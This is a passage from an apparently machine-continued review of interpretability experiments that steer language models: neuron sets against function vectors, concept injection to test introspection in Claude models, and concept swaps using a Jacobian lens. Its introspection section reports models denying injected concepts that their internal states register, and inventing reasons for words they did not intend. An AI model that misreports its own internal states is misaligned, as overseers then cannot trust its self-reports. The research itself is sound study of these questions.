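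and multiplied it by a gradient to estimate how much the change would raise the right answer's logit. They began with the neurons that had the highest estimates. Then they repeatedly recalculated the estimates with the changes in place, replacing some neurons and adjusting how far they pushed each one.

They compared these sets with *function vectors*, an established method that averages the outputs of influential attention heads and adds the result to the residual stream as one direction. The table gives average accuracy on prompts without examples. The function vectors had an advantage because they were added at the best layer for each task.

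| Model and type of task | No intervention | Function vector | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, answer not in the prompt | 2% | 57% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2, answer in the prompt | 28% | 63% | 98% |
| Qwen 3, answer not in the prompt | 4% | 33% | 87% |
| Qwen 3, answer in the prompt | 3% | 43% | 98% |

Sixty-four neurons are fewer than 0.1% of those in the models' attention heads, and in Qwen between 4 and 32 were often enough. But the comparison also reflects a difference in method, because Ernst and colleagues fitted each set of neurons to its task, while a function vector is mostly an average. Without the repeated adjustments, 64 neurons still beat the function vectors on the tasks in the first and third rows, but by much less, scoring 66% in Llama and 53% in Qwen.

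A second test compared the method with stronger alternatives. On AxBench, which measures how well a method can work a given concept into open-ended replies, sets of neurons did about as well as recent methods that use directions. This suggests that a small set of neurons can match a direction, which is surprising if concepts are spread over thousands of neurons.

The neurons were much less predictable individually. Ernst and colleagues took the 16 neurons with the highest estimates for translating English into French and changed some of them one at a time. Changing some neurons lowered the right answer's logit, and the effects were not proportional to the size of the change. When they changed neurons in pairs, the best result required changing each neuron by a different amount. Researchers who test one neuron at a time could therefore easily misjudge a neuron that belongs to an effective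 set.

Many of the neurons were also shared across concepts. For 150 concepts that the method steered successfully, each with a set of 256 neurons, 81 neurons each appeared in more than 80% of the sets. These neurons therefore made up at least a quarter of each set on average, and they probably help the model express whatever concept the other neurons in the set promote. Related concepts tended to share more neurons, so the sets still contained some information about meaning.

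The starting dose in these experiments is natural, since adding the typical change brings a neuron to about its average value when examples are present. Later adjustments can move it away from that value. The pattern across neurons is still unnatural, because real examples change many neurons and the intervention adjusts very few of them. The effect often matched that of ten real examples, but the team measured only whether the first token of the answer was right.

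### When a model reports an injected concept

A person whose visual cortex is electrically stimulated can report that something odd has happened. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether language models can likewise report something unusual when an experimenter adds a concept to their internal state. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, first published the experiments in 2025.

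To get a vector for a word, he recorded the model's state just before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by that word, then subtracted the average state for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the vector to the residual stream and asked whether the model detected anything. A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then identified it correctly. This rule excludes cases where the vector makes the model write the word and the model then infers the injection from its own text.

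At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so their false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. Models with no assistant training gave many false alarms, as did some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, so a high detection rate in those models would be weak evidence that they can detect an injection.

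Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. The vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", which is evidence against a general bias toward "yes". The model still reported an injection on 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it did not need to claim a detection to mention the injected concept. Random vectors worked less well, producing detections on only 9 of 100 trials even when they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength.

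The results again depended on the strength of the injection, and also on the prompt. According to VentureBeat, weak injections often went undetected, while strong ones caused what the researchers called "brain damage", in which the injected concept took over the model's replies. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

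The later study *Latent Introspection* found an even larger effect of the prompt. The model denied the injections in its replies, but its internal states contained clear signs that it had detected them. Giving it accurate information about how introspection in AI models works raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The information it recovered about which of nine concepts had been injected rose from 0.62 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would require about 3.17 bits, so the model still often got the concept wrong.

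Lindsey's vectors come from real activity, but he usually doubled them and added them to a conversation about something else. He chose unrelated conversations deliberately, because the model is supposed to detect something out of place. The model's report isn't the concept's normal effect either, since a model doesn't normally say that someone has planted the thought of bread in it when a user mentions bread. In another experiment, Lindsey injected a word while the models read a sentence. They could often name the word and also copy the sentence correctly, so injecting the word was not simply like adding it to the text.

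In another experiment, injecting a concept vector came much closer to reproducing the concept's normal effect. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model said the word was an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" earlier in the conversation, the model more often said the word was intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. A model that really had been about to say "bread" should also say the word was intended. Injecting the vector after the word did not have this effect, so the timing mattered as well as the content.

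### Swapping a spider for an ant

Adding a concept to a model's state does not remove competing concepts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead replaced one concept with another. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, making this one of the few causal studies on a large commercial model.

The researchers first computed a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, using a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream would alter the model's final state at the same position and at later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts. They combined the result with the vectors that the model uses to score tokens. On average, moving the residual stream along a token's direction makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately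 or later.

In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens found it in the middle layers. The team then measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the state contained and exchanged the two amounts. If the state contained 5 of "spider" and 1 of "ant", for example, the swap would be

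new state = old state − 4 × spider + 4 × ant

After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with this kind of hidden step, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "ant" direction might already contain some of the answer "6", so Gurnee and colleagues also tried swapping the answers directly. The swap of the hidden concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than the answer swap, which suggests that later layers used the concept to work out the answer. The researchers also applied the same swap of "France" and "China" to questions about capitals, languages and continents, and each answer changed accordingly. However, in 192 trials with various concepts, the swap succeeded in only 76, or in 101 at double strength. It failed mostly where the original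 concept's direction was weak before the swap.

The team also tested whether other representations of the concept would work as well as these directions. They built a second vector for each hidden concept without using the lens and split it into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The first part carried only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28% of trials, and on only 6% when the team stopped the change from spreading into the lens directions. A component's share of the variance can therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the answer.

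Removing these directions gave evidence that the model needs them for some tasks. At each token, the team removed the ten most active directions, except those for words the model was about to produce. Doing this over a wide range of layers caused selective damage, unlike removing a super weight. Accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice tests and sentiment judgements hardly fell.

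The swap is gentler than clamping a feature at ten times its maximum, because both amounts come from the state. The result is still unnatural, because it combines the direction for "ant" with everything else the model had represented about spiders, and no ordinary text should produce that mixture.

After the swap, the model gave the number of legs as if the question had been about an ant. Other tests revealed a limit. In these, the model read passages in Spanish, and the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read the question that followed.

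| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| name the language | Spanish | French |
| name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| continue the passage | continues in Spanish | continues in Spanish |
| say whether the passage changes language partway | yes, correctly | yes, correctly |

The pattern was similar across eight passages. A real French passage would also have changed the third result, so the swap reproduced only some of the concept's normal effects. The passage was still in Spanish, and the model evidently did not need the word's direction to keep writing in Spanish. Forcing Liu's language neuron had nearly the opposite effect, making a model write in Chinese even when the prompt asked for English.
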